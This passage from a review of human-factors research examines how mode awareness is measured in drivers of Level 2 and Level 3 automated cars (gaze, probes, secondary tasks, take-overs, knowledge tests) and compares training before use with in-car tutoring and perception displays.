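Gaze is one of the few measures that can be taken continuously without interrupting the driver. Salmon and colleagues wrote in their review of the methods that eye trackers could not be used outside the laboratory, but production cars, including the BMW, now have cameras that check the driver's attention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024) found that glance measures featured prominently in statistical models that predicted drivers' knowledge of adaptive cruise control.

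But people can look at something without taking it in. The commuter might have her eyes on the road while she plans a meeting. Her gaze also doesn't show why she is looking there. Someone who watches the road in Level 3 may be confused about the mode, or may just like to see where she is going.

Other bodily signals are even harder to interpret. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) lists heart-rate variability and skin conductance among the measures of mode confusion, because confusion may increase stress or mental load. But a lorry cutting in may do the same. The sensors can also get in the driver's way.

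### Secondary tasks, mode errors and take-overs

A driver who reads messages in Level 3 and stops when the car changes to Level 2 seems to know the difference between the two. Forster, Geisel and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Non-Driving Related Tasks as a Non-Intrusive Measure for Mode Awareness*, tested whether such behaviour could measure this understanding. They put 49 BMW employees in a moving simulator with a tablet, on which the task was to find and touch the largest circle in a field of circles. Participants could do this whenever the automation was on, if they felt safe and comfortable, and they received no reward or score. Each participant drove five blocks, with six switches between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in each block. The researchers counted touches in the 20 seconds after each switch and in the 20 seconds before the next one.

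In the first block, participants averaged 0.39 touches just after switching from manual driving to Level 3, and 0.06 after switching from manual to Level 2. By the fifth block, the averages were 1.57 and 0.47. Participants distinguished between the modes, and more so as they became familiar with the system. Engagement levelled off at the third block, which suggests that a study with only one or two switches may underestimate how differently people behave in the two modes.

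The increase in Level 2 is harder to interpret. Participants may have become less careful about their duty to watch. But the instructions allowed them to use the tablet in either mode, and in Level 2 the car prompted them to put their hands back on the wheel after 15 seconds off it. Some may have known which mode was active and judged that one quick touch was safe.

Researchers also use secondary tasks in almost the opposite way. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe studies that treat worse performance on a secondary task as a sign of confusion, because they assume confusion takes up mental effort. In the study by Forster and colleagues, by contrast, a low number of touches in Level 2 suggests that the driver knows she should be watching the road.

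A mode error is more direct evidence, because the person does something that would make sense in another mode. Researchers can count how often drivers take their hands off the wheel when the car is not steering, or press a button that has a different function in the current mode. Drivers often do not notice these errors, so a survey that relied on them to report their own would probably miss many. Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite an on-road study in which participants frequently realized they had the mode wrong only because the researchers in the car told them or the car moved unexpectedly, and not because of the display.

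An action that looks like a mode error can have another cause. Plum and Shi discuss a driver who answers a text message in Level 2. She may think the car is in Level 3, or she may know that it is in Level 2 and care more about the message. A driver who is wrong about the mode may also do the right thing by chance or because the display prompted her. Plum and Shi suggest that each of these possibilities has its own probability. For illustration, suppose that 10 drivers in 100 are wrong about the mode and 8 of them text, while 18 of the other 90 text although they know the mode. A researcher who counted all 26 texting drivers as confused would be wrong about 18 of them.

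Take-overs show whether a driver can act when the automation stops. After a take-over request, researchers time how long she takes to look at the road, put her hands on the wheel, and first steer or brake. They also assess how well she takes over, using measures such as her sharpest braking and steering, the number of crashes, and the time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, so if she is approaching a stationary car 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, it is 2.5 seconds.

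A driver's fast response to a take-over request does not show that she knew the mode beforehand, because the request prompts her to take control. A silent failure in Level 2 is a better test. The car stops steering properly without warning, so only a driver who is watching will notice in time. Still, Kurpiers and colleagues caution that take-over performance alone cannot identify a mode-awareness problem. A driver may respond late because she is tired, briefly distracted or not very skilled.

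Human observers can also rate behaviour. In one military method, experts watch infantry leaders in the field and score 28 behaviours from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). A driving instructor in the passenger seat could similarly rate, for example, whether the commuter checks the display after each mode change. This can work during real operation, but Salmon and colleagues question how accurately an observer can judge what is in someone else's mind, and people may behave differently when they know someone is rating them.

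### Combining knowledge and behaviour

Kurpiers and colleagues designed their method for a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The method has a knowledge part, which tests what drivers believe about the modes, and a behaviour part, which tests whether they do what each mode requires.

The knowledge part is a questionnaire in five parts, which drivers answer before and after the drive:

1. Drivers rate their own knowledge of each system from 1 to 7.
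2. They state the two main features of each system in their own words. The examiner marks the answers against a list of mandatory and optional points.
3. They read detailed statements about abilities, limits and responsibilities, and either match each one to a system or mark it true or false.
4. They identify the symbols for each mode.
5. They show that they know how to switch each system on and off.

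The last two parts matter because a driver who does not recognise a symbol or picks the wrong button can easily lose track of the mode.

The behaviour part takes place in a simulator. After a practice drive, participants drive manually for a short time to provide a baseline. They then drive in Level 2, switch to Level 3 until the car issues a take-over request, and return to Level 2. Each automated drive lasts about 8 to 10 minutes, which should be long enough to get used to the system but too short to cause much fatigue. The automation works perfectly until the end of the second Level 2 drive, when the car goes straight on at a bend without warning.

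This sequence is deliberately difficult. Level 2 and Level 3 look alike while nothing goes wrong, and the driver has just spent several minutes in a mode that let her stop watching. Kurpiers and colleagues argue that safety tests should cover such worst cases because accidents tend to happen in them.

The researchers compare drivers' attention with what each mode requires. Level 2 leaves the driver responsible for noticing every problem, so she should look at the road and instruments as much as when driving manually. She should also watch as closely in the second Level 2 drive as in the first. In Level 3 she may look away but does not have to, so continued watching is not evidence of confusion.

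Kurpiers and colleagues illustrate this with results from a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues. Participants looked at the centre of the road 89% of the time in manual driving, 51% in a Level 2 drive before they had used Level 3, and 18% in a second Level 2 drive afterwards. With manual driving as the requirement, they fell short by 38 percentage points in the first Level 2 drive and 71 in the second. When the car failed to follow a bend, only 16% took over before it started to leave the road, and 29% still had not taken over when it had left the road completely.

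These figures show that participants neglected their duty to watch the road. The questionnaire and an interview after the drive are meant to find out why. A driver with a faulty mental model should mark "the driver must watch the road in Level 2" as false. A driver who confused the modes should mark it as true but say in the interview that she thought the car was still in Level 3. If a driver knew both the mode and her duty, very high ratings on a trust scale would point to over-trust.

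Tiredness could explain part of the fall from 51% to 18%, because the order of the drives is fixed. Kurpiers and colleagues suggest measuring sleepiness, but a comparison group that drove in Level 2 twice, with no Level 3 drive in between, would test this more directly. The figures for the centre of the road also leave out glances at the mirrors and instruments, which are part of supervising the car.

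In one test for adequate attention, drivers are assumed to have mode awareness if their attention in Level 2 is not significantly lower than in manual driving. This test is too easy to pass in a small study, where even a large fall in attention may not reach statistical significance. It would be safer to decide beforehand how much of a fall is acceptable and then require evidence that the true fall is smaller.

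Kurpiers and colleagues had not yet validated the method, and they say it works in this form only in a simulator. Attention ratios may differ greatly between a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, and a motorway, so the method compares each driver with her own baseline. Researchers cannot stage the silent failure on a public road. They would have to wait for the car to reach a limit by itself, which could take hundreds of trips.

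## Do the measures agree with one another?

The correlations between measures such as knowledge tests, probes and eye tracking are mostly weak, partly because the measures are noisy and partly because they capture different things. If they all measured the same understanding, drivers who did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Plum and Shi describe high correlations between indicators as the ideal grounds for believing that they reflect one hidden mental state.

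### The AAA Foundation experiment

In *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers’ Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*, a 2024 study for the AAA Foundation, Hungund, McDonough and colleagues tested which measures track what a driver knows. They first collected more than 120 measures from articles, engineering standards and earlier datasets, and sorted them into nine classes: transfers of control, other interactions with the system, vehicle control, crashes and near misses, knowledge and confidence in it, attitudes such as trust, workload, usability, and attention. Many of these measures had no established link with knowledge.

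They then ran an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead but leaves steering to the driver. The 65 participants drove simulators in Massachusetts and Washington, DC. Their average age was 29, and 37% had used adaptive cruise control before.

To get a wide spread of knowledge, the researchers gave more training to people who already knew more. People who got at most one of four screening questions right saw three slides on what the system does and how to switch it on and off. Those who got at least three right saw thirteen slides, which also covered the system's limits and the situations where it might fail. The researchers randomly assigned those who got two right to one of the two sets. Everyone then took a 20-item knowledge test and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers judged the other measures against the test score.

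Each participant completed three drives. The system could handle some scenes, such as pedestrians on the pavement, but the driver had to take over in others, such as fog, a group of cyclists, or an oncoming car in the wrong lane. A recorded voice also asked questions ("Is ACC currently active?") and gave instructions, such as to change the set speed.

The researchers used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to see how well each group of measures predicted the test scores. They fitted the models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. R² is roughly the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

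| Data the model used | R² without driver information | R² with driver information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Scenes the system could handle | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Scenes that required a take-over | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Spoken questions and instructions | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Ratings of confidence, trust, acceptance and workload | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Everything together | Not reported | 0.18 |

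Without driver information, the take-over scenes accounted for the most variation, but still only about a fifth. Hungund and colleagues recommend confidence and acceptance as "strong predictors of knowledge", but these ratings alone accounted for only 0.05 of the variation. Adding driver information (age, gender, race or ethnicity, driving experience, weekly mileage, previous use of the system, and test site) raised the figure to 0.44. There is no result for driver information alone, so it is unclear how much the ratings added. An examiner could also use driver information to learn whether people like the commuter usually understand cruise control, but not whether she does.

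How often and how long drivers glanced at the road and the instrument panel were the most useful measures in all the driving data. Speed, braking and crashes mattered mainly in take-over scenes. Even when the voice asked questions, almost all the most important measures were glances, and the accuracy of the answers mattered less. These rankings show how much a model relied on a measure but not in which direction, so an examiner cannot use them to determine how often a knowledgeable driver checks the panel.

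The exact figures deserve little weight. A fifth of 65 drivers is only 13, so one or two unusual people can change R² a lot. The researchers also used the test results to choose the models' settings, which tends to make models look more accurate than they are. For the take-over scenes, adding driver information raised R² from 0.19 to 0.28, but the typical prediction error also grew slightly, from 2.27 points to 2.34.

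The test used as the standard measured lasting knowledge, so glances that predict its scores poorly could still be a good measure of momentary awareness.

### Behaviour that suits the mode

Researchers often infer mode awareness when a driver's behaviour suits the active mode, and mode confusion when it doesn't. Plum and Shi (2025) argue that this inference skips several steps. Their tree branches first on whether the driver correctly understands the system and its mode, then on whether she acts suitably. The inference fails on two of the four paths, where an aware driver acts unsuitably or a confused driver acts suitably.

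A driver who is confused about the mode may still behave correctly by chance, because the display prompts her, or out of habit. Someone who has driven manually for twenty years, for example, may keep watching the road in Level 2 without noticing which mode is on. A driver who knows the mode may still fail to do what it requires because she is bored, tired or distracted, trusts the car too much, or has decided the risk is worth taking.

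Deliberate neglect of monitoring seems to be common. Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, tracked the eyes of 30 people during an hour's simulator drive. Monitoring declined substantially in Level 2, and declined further the longer the system worked reliably, which is consistent with growing boredom or trust. Interviews afterwards indicated that more than half the participants had known that the car was in Level 2 and that they had to monitor it. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that all of them were confused about the mode and recommended a clearer display, which would have shown most of them something they already knew. The interviews aren't conclusive either, since people who lost track of the mode may not remember doing so or may not want to admit it.

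Plum and Shi propose combining measures so that one can rule out alternative explanations for another's results. They also want researchers to treat awareness as a matter of degree, because a driver can be right about the mode but wrong about one of its limits. They point out that studies usually measure mode awareness as one outcome when evaluating a display, and that few examine how to measure it. Some definitions cover only the active mode, while others also require the driver to know which other modes the car has, so two studies can reach different conclusions about the same driver without either being wrong.

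Earlier studies used an equally mixed set of measures. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* covers 23 studies, selected from 218 articles published between 1988 and 2019. During the drive, researchers used freeze probes, eye fixations, reaction times to failures, secondary tasks, and counts of how often drivers switched the automation off unnecessarily. After the drive, they used surveys, self-ratings, experimenters' ratings and coding of behaviour. No single tool measured all three of mode awareness, mode confusion and mode errors, so the review suggests pairing freeze probes with coding of what the driver does.

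When researchers don't want to pause the drive, the review prefers measuring eye fixations and how quickly drivers react to failures. These are behavioural measures, so Plum and Shi's objection applies fully to them. Take-over studies have a related problem. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers have no standard set of metrics, which makes their findings hard to consolidate.

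### Correlations between probes, ratings and performance

Studies that gave the same people several measures at once mostly concern situation awareness in general, among pilots, controllers and medical staff as well as drivers. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covers 14 systematic reviews of such studies. Most studies that compared SART self-ratings with probes found no significant correlation, although some found a moderate one. Eye tracking did somewhat better. Four of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure.

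The words "at least one" matter because a study that tries several eye measures is more likely to get a positive result by chance. The same problem affects some of the best-known figures on probes. Endsley reported in a review that the average correlation with task performance was 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers, the overall average for awareness measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

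Endsley also gave a measure full marks for predicting performance in any paper with at least one significant result. Bakdash and colleagues worked out how easy that is. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the typical number, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. The typical paper reported three results:

1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Such a paper would get full marks about 79% of the time. If there were no true correlation, a paper with three independent tests at the usual 5% level would still get full marks 14% of the time. Endsley used the same kind of counting for sensitivity, which is how often a measure detects an expected difference between conditions. SAGAT scored 94% when researchers had used it as intended, and SPAM scored 64%. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, and SAGAT has more validity evidence than the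 other tools, but the gap between 94% and 64% is not a reliable measure of how much better it is.

A broader meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and also found a positive association, which it called moderate.

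The correlations are weak partly because random error in either measure pulls them towards zero. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a probe has a reliability of 0.5 and a performance score has a reliability of 0.7, that factor is √0.35, or about 0.59, and a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.3. Probes can be that unreliable. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Performance also depends on skill, reflexes and luck, so a training programme could raise probe scores without improving take-overs. Anyone who claims that training makes driving safer therefore has to measure the driving too.

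### Why confidence can rise while knowledge does not

A driver's confidence can grow from experiences that teach her nothing. An uneventful trip, for example, makes the car feel familiar and seems to confirm all her beliefs about it, including the false ones.

Suppose the commuter takes a 20-item test in her first week and gets 14 right, with an average confidence of 60%. After a hundred quiet trips she again gets 14 right, but her average confidence is now 85%. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but she has gone from 10 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident.

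Yet confidence ranked highest among the ratings in the AAA Foundation experiment, while other studies that Hungund and colleagues cite found that it often diverged from knowledge. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the commuter's neighbour gets 10 items right on both occasions, while his confidence rises from 40% to 65%. On either date the more confident driver is also the more knowledgeable one, so a researcher who compared the two drivers on a single day would find confidence a useful guide to knowledge. But it would not show whether either driver had learned anything between the two dates. The experiment may also have strengthened the link between confidence and knowledge, because the participants who knew more to begin with had just read ten extra slides, which could have raised both.

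Self-ratings of awareness seem to follow confidence more than accuracy. In one study that used QUASA, which collects both, SART scores correlated positively with people's confidence in their answers and negatively with how many they got right.

### Which combination to use

To support a claim that a driver understands the system's state, the best combination is a knowledge test scored by topic, probes about the mode and her duties, a record of her gaze or secondary tasks over the same minutes, and a short interview about any neglect. Self-ratings do not belong in the evidence for understanding, though comparing confidence with accuracy helps to find drivers who are wrong and sure of it. The value of the combination lies partly in the disagreements. For a driver in Level 2, they might point to the following:

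| Knowledge test: who must watch in Level 2? | Probe: which mode is active? | Does she watch the road? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | She understands the state |
| Right | Right | No | Boredom, tiredness, over-trust or a deliberate choice |
| Right | Wrong | No | Mode confusion |
| Wrong | Right | No | A faulty mental model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Habit, chance or a prompt from the display |

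Requiring a pass on every measure makes a lucky pass rarer, but it also fails more drivers who understand the system's state. If a driver who doesn't understand the state has a 40% chance of passing each of three independent measures, she has a 6% chance of passing all three. A driver who does understand it, with a 90% chance on each, has a 73% chance of passing all three. Real measures are not fully independent, since a display that prompts the right answer to a probe may also prompt the right behaviour, so the chance of a lucky pass is higher than 6%.

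Researchers should also include some drives without questions, to check whether the probes are making drivers look at the display more often. Other gaps are harder to close. Someone who passes in a simulator, knowing that an examiner is watching, may still text during a dull drive in Level 2. A test can cover only the limits its designers thought of, and a pass is weak evidence of how the same driver will do after a software update and six months without a fault.

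## Driving experiments: training before use and training during use

Almost any training looks effective compared with no training, so a fair test of training during use compares it with an adequate lesson beforehand. Most experiments on driver training have studied lessons given before the first drive, and nearly all used simulators.

### Manuals, quizzes and practice sessions

In *User Education in Automated Driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) compared a manual with an interactive tutorial for a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The participants were 24 BMW employees in three groups of eight. Everyone read a general description, which explained that the driver must keep watching the traffic in Level 2 but not in Level 3. One group got nothing more. Another also read a four-page manual. The third took a seven-question quiz on how to switch between modes, with an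 explanation after each answer, and had to get every question right to finish. Each group had at most ten minutes.

Participants then rated statements about each level from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement, true of Level 3, was that the system could be activated only below a certain speed. Its average rating was 4.00 after the general description, 6.27 after the manual and 6.12 after the quiz. Another statement, false for Level 2, was that the system was unavailable on some stretches of road. The manual group gave it an average rating of 2.37 and the quiz group 4.37, close to the middle of the scale. Both lessons had described the restrictions on Level 3 and left people to infer that Level 2 had none.

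In the simulator, an experimenter rated how well each participant switched between modes, from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

| Switch | General description only | Manual | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

Neither lesson helped with the switch from Level 3 to Level 2, when the commuter has to start watching the road again. In groups of eight, one confused person can shift an average by half a point, so the smaller differences mean little. The ratings also measure how well people operate the controls. Since all three groups had already read about who must watch the road, the experiment can't show which lesson teaches that best.

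Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023), in *Is text-based user manual enough?*, compared a written guide, a video and an interactive guide. People who had the written guide knew less about strategy (roughly, when to do what) than the other two groups, and less about procedures than the video group. The interactive guide improved how people took over driving. An AI assistant that answers questions using the manual seems to teach about as much as the manual alone, although its users reason better about how the car's features work together.

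Practice before the first drive can help more than explanation. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) divided 84 people with little or no knowledge of automated cars into four groups of 21. One group had no training. The other three spent about an hour on the same material, which covered the automation's abilities and limits, the effects of distraction and over-trust, and how to take over and hand back control. One of the three read and watched it on a monitor. The other two also practised in a virtual-reality headset, one with a game controller and one with a steering wheel and pedals.

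On a 15-question test straight afterwards, the untrained group averaged 32%, the video group 46%, and the two practice groups 63% and 66%. Everyone then drove a simulated Level 3 car while watching a nature series on a tablet. The car gave a spoken warning ten seconds before each take-over. At the first urgent take-over, where a stopped car blocked the lane, the untrained group took 4.63 seconds to respond, the video group 3.72, and the practice groups 2.94 and 2.83. At 120 km/h, a car travels 60 metres in the 1.8 seconds between the slowest and fastest groups' responses.

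By the second urgent take-over, the groups no longer differed in response time. The group that had practised with a wheel and pedals also steered more steadily at first, but this advantage disappeared after the second urgent take-over. In that group, 38% reported moderate or severe dizziness from the headset and 43% reported disorientation.

Ebnali and colleagues conclude that untrained drivers learn about automation by experiencing it. But drivers in the study had three urgent take-overs in one simulator session, while a car owner may wait months for the first. The drive also came after the training tour with only an optional half-hour break between them, so nobody knows how much of the trained drivers' early advantage would last that long.

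In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues examined whether the kind of information found in owner's manuals helps drivers decide when to take over from the automation. Participants' scores on an initial knowledge test did not predict how they used the automation in the simulator.

Giving people complete information still helps. *The impact of a priori information on drivers' mental models* compared complete with incomplete information in 45 people before they first drove a car with Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Feinauer's thesis, which includes this work, concludes that instruction improved drivers' mental models and their attitudes to the car. Feinauer also found, in an online study of 220 people, that feedback on learners' progress increased their motivation. A game-like lesson based on that finding improved motivation, mental models and reliance in a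 simulator study of 65 people.

### What drivers discover and what they forget

A driver's mental model starts to change with experience as soon as the lesson ends. Beggiato studied these changes in the thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. In one experiment, 51 drivers each received one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. The realistic description listed all potential failures, the idealised one listed none, and the third was wrong.

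Drivers did discover limits that nobody had mentioned. The idealised description raised trust and acceptance only at the start, and both then declined steadily as unexpected limits appeared. The more effort drivers needed to correct their mental models, the less they trusted and accepted the system.

Drivers can also forget limits they once knew. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed new ACC users on real roads. Learning levelled off after about five drives, or three and a half hours, and situations drivers had not met for a long time could fade from their mental models.

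If the dealer tells the commuter in April that Level 2 automation works poorly in snow, she may have forgotten by December. Unlike a manual, the car could help by reminding her on the first freezing morning.

### A tutor in the car

Forster, Hergeth and colleagues considered teaching people as they drive and decided against it. They argued that drivers switch on the automation to be relieved of driving and don't want to sit through a long explanation first. They also pointed out that airlines train pilots before they use automated systems, not during use. But pilots also learn a great deal on the job, as Casner and Hutchins observed, which weakens the comparison with aviation. The objection to long explanations is a good reason to keep messages short.

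*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier tutor by Simon that coached drivers by voice in using adaptive cruise control. The tutor adapted its advice to the traffic and to the hardest braking the driver was comfortable with. Its users braked less sharply and made fewer unnecessary take-overs, although these rose slightly in some situations on the third drive.

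Boelhouwer and colleagues extended the idea to a simulated Level 2 car with five functions, such as keeping its distance, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights. Nineteen people had the tutor during their first hour of driving. Another nineteen spent ten minutes reading a brochure with the same information, then drove the same ten scenes. In each scene the driver had to decide whether the automation could cope. It could in five of them, but in the rest the car would crash unless the driver switched the automation off, for instance in fog or when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus.

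The tutor used a recorded voice and pictures on the windscreen, and it taught in three steps:

1. While the participant drove manually on an empty, straight road, the voice explained one function and its limits.
2. As the critical point approached, it gave a short reminder of the relevant limit, such as that the car cannot function reliably in heavy fog.
3. Afterwards it commented on the driver's decision. It explained why leaving the automation on had been unsafe, or why switching it off had been unnecessary.

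The voice tutor never told drivers to switch the automation off or that they could safely leave it on. It said less when the traffic was complicated. After a ten-minute break, everyone drove eight more scenes without the tutor. Eleven people from each group returned two weeks later and drove another eight scenes, again without the tutor.

| Drivers' decisions | With the tutor in the first session | With the brochure |
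|---|---|---|
| First session: automation on when unsafe | 13 of 95 (14%) | 27 of 95 (28%) |
| First session: automation off unnecessarily | 33 of 95 (35%) | 37 of 94 (39%) |
| Two weeks later: automation on when unsafe | 2 of 44 (5%) | 6 of 44 (14%) |
| Two weeks later: automation off unnecessarily | 15 of 44 (34%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |

In the first session, the tutor halved the number of dangerous decisions. Two weeks later, its users still made fewer dangerous decisions, but they unnecessarily switched off the automation about twice as often as the brochure group. They might have learned to recognise the car's limits or just become more cautious.

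Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. Let *H* be the proportion of safe scenes in which drivers left the automation on, and *F* the proportion of unsafe scenes in which they did so. Two weeks after the training, sensitivity was:

Tutor: *d*′ = *z*(29/44) − *z*(2/44) = 0.41 + 1.69 ≈ 2.1

Brochure: *d*′ = *z*(37/44) − *z*(6/44) = 1.00 + 1.10 ≈ 2.1

In the first session, sensitivity, the ability to tell safe scenes from unsafe ones, was about 1.5 with the tutor and 0.8 with the brochure. When drivers came back, the two groups were equally sensitive, as sceptics of training during use would predict. But bias was about +0.6 for the tutor group and zero for the brochure group, so the tutor group had become more cautious. Boelhouwer and colleagues suspected this, because the tutor kept stressing the car's limits.

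The extra caution is still worth having in Level 2, but it could become a problem if drivers switch the system off so often that they stop using it. The figures are also uncertain because they pool decisions from only 11 people per group. With six dangerous errors in one group and two in the other, one careless driver could account for much of the difference.

The brochure group may have caught up partly by crashing. Whenever a participant hit something, a crash sounded and the scene ended, which is a memorable lesson and harmless in a simulator. Drivers on the road can't learn that way, so the first hour matters more than the eventual tie suggests. But the brochure group had 24 collisions in the first session and the tutor group had 20, and chance could easily explain that difference.

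Drivers with the tutor also took over earlier in some scenes. In fog, they switched off the automation with an average of 11.3 seconds to collision, against 3.5 seconds in the brochure group. In the scene with the pedestrian behind the bus, the averages were 6.2 and 3.7 seconds. The tutor had just reminded these drivers of the limit they were approaching, so the reminder may have warned them as well as taught them. When the groups drove without the tutor, they no longer differed reliably in how early they took over.

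Other features of the experiment may have made the difference between the groups smaller than it would be on the road. After every scene, a researcher asked each participant whether the car could have handled it safely and why, which probably taught both groups something. The comparison group was also better prepared than the many owners who never read the brochure.

The experiment also cannot show which of the three steps helped drivers learn. Drivers may learn most from the feedback after a mistake, but everyone who received feedback had also heard the explanation and the reminder. Feinauer's online study tested feedback separately, but only for lessons away from the car.

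Boelhouwer and colleagues did not measure distraction, which is the largest gap in their results. They expected the pictures to draw some glances away from the centre of the road. The tutor's users took over earlier and braked more gently, so the messages don't seem to have slowed them down, but every introduction took place on an empty road. A researcher also triggered the feedback by hand, whereas a real tutor would have to detect by itself when to give feedback. A car can probably detect fog or a parked bus, but it is harder to see how it could remind the driver about an obstacle it has failed to detect.

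### The same lesson before and during the drive

The tutor experiment did not isolate timing, because the tutor also gave reminders and feedback that the brochure could not. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* (2023), which is also part of Feinauer's thesis, comes closer. In that study, 32 people learned to use a simulated car with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Half followed a tutorial during their first drive, and the other half received the same information before it. Three weeks later, everyone completed a test drive without support.

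Both groups developed adequate mental models and trusted the car. The group that learned during the drive accepted the automation more readily and coped better with a silent failure. As in several of the experiments above, the groups had similar knowledge but behaved differently.

This is the best direct evidence that a lesson can work at least as well during the drive as before it, but the study is small. With 16 people in each group, a difference must be about one standard deviation, which is large, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The two groups' mental models could therefore have differed by a useful amount without the study detecting it. Using a simulator also removes the main worry about teaching people while they drive, which is that a driver listening to a lesson may crash.

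### Showing drivers what the car perceives

A display can also teach drivers without explaining each event. If it shows which objects the car has recognised, the driver can see which ones the car misses while nothing is going wrong. Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested such a display with 18 people aged 20 to 25 in a simulated Level 2 car. The car's software recognised cars, buses and lorries but not motorcycles or traffic cones. For one group, a head-up display drew a box around every object the software had recognised, so a motorcycle appeared without one. The other group drove without the display.

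For most of each drive, the hazards stayed in the neighbouring lane. Near the end, either a car pulled out from a side road or cones appeared in the participant's lane, and the participant had to act to avoid a crash. Participants answered 18 questions about the system before the first drive and after each of the two drives.

By the end, drivers with the display better understood the system's difficulties with motorcycles than the comparison group did. The groups also differed in their beliefs about bicycles, which were not among the staged hazards, so drivers with the display may have generalised from motorcycles to similar vehicles. With so many questions, a few differences will appear by chance. The result for recognising motorcycles survives a strict correction for this, but the results for bicycles do not.

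The groups gave similar answers about whether the system could cope safely with cones and with cars from side roads. By then, everyone had encountered both as real hazards, so the comparison group had probably learned about them from experience. This agrees with Beggiato's findings and suggests that a perception display is most useful for limits that have not yet caused trouble.

However, the two groups took about equally long to intervene, and some participants said afterwards that they had been looking at the display when the hazard appeared. A driver who is studying the display has less attention for hazards the car doesn't detect. The display stayed on throughout, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would remember the blind spots without it. One possible compromise is to show the boxes only in the first few weeks or only in light traffic, but Yang and colleagues did not test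 this.

### Can a good display replace training?

If the display always made the mode and the driver's duties obvious, the commuter might not need any training beforehand. Tinga and colleagues tested this idea with a display that used several cues. It coloured the cabin white for manual driving, amber for assisted driving, and purple for modes in which the car drove itself. As a change of mode approached, a bar of light on the steering wheel shrank and a timer counted down. The central screen greyed out apps such as email when the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

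Eighteen people, in groups of three, tried the display in a virtual-reality headset and said aloud what they thought it meant. They knew that a driver's duties can change during a trip, but had no explanation of the display. After each group, the team fixed the problems it had found. Over the six rounds, the team's rating of participants' understanding rose from 6.0 to 8.4 out of 10, and the number of problems fell from 13 to 6.

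These results are encouraging, since nobody had explained the display. They show that people can work out most of it when they have nothing else to do. The participants weren't driving. They looked at each mode for three minutes and never experienced a change from one to another. The trial also had no comparison group and only three participants in each round, and the raters included the people who had designed the display.

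Some misunderstandings persisted through all six rounds. The icon for the equivalent of Level 3 showed one hand on the wheel in a dotted outline, and some people thought they had to hold the wheel with one hand. Only people who had already heard of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping understood their abbreviations. Some people thought the timer was counting down to the next turn. Tinga and colleagues expected explanation or experience to solve such problems. They had listed guidance for first-time users among the eight design requirements, but left it out of this trial to see how well the display worked without it.

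Drivers also need to learn that the design uses one name, "piloted driving", both for a mode in which they must stay ready to take over and for one in which they could sleep. A dimmer light and a steering wheel that moves away mark the difference, but some participants did not notice the wheel move. A driver who doesn't know there are two modes has no reason to look for these signs.

A different problem with ambient lights is that drivers may understand them but ignore them. In a simulator experiment, 32 people drove a route three times, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. One drive used only icons and sounds to show the mode. The other two added coloured lights in the steering wheel, below the windscreen and in the footwell, either steady or with a brief blink at each mode change. Riddles appeared on a tablet during manual driving and Level 2, when participants were not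 supposed to answer them.

In Level 2, participants answered 10 of 32 riddles with the icons alone, 7 with the blinking lights and 5 with the steady ones. These numbers are too small to establish that the lights made a difference. Most of those who answered said they had known they shouldn't, but that the task seemed easy enough to do while supervising the car. The neglect was deliberate, as it was for many drivers in the eye-tracking study by Boos and colleagues. Such drivers might respond to a convincing account of what Level 2 can miss while they are typing, though none of these experiments tested this.

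Displays and training therefore serve different purposes. A good display reduces how much a driver has to memorise about symbols and buttons, but it does little to prepare her for a limit that hasn't appeared yet or to persuade her that a system that seems perfect needs watching.

### Missing comparisons

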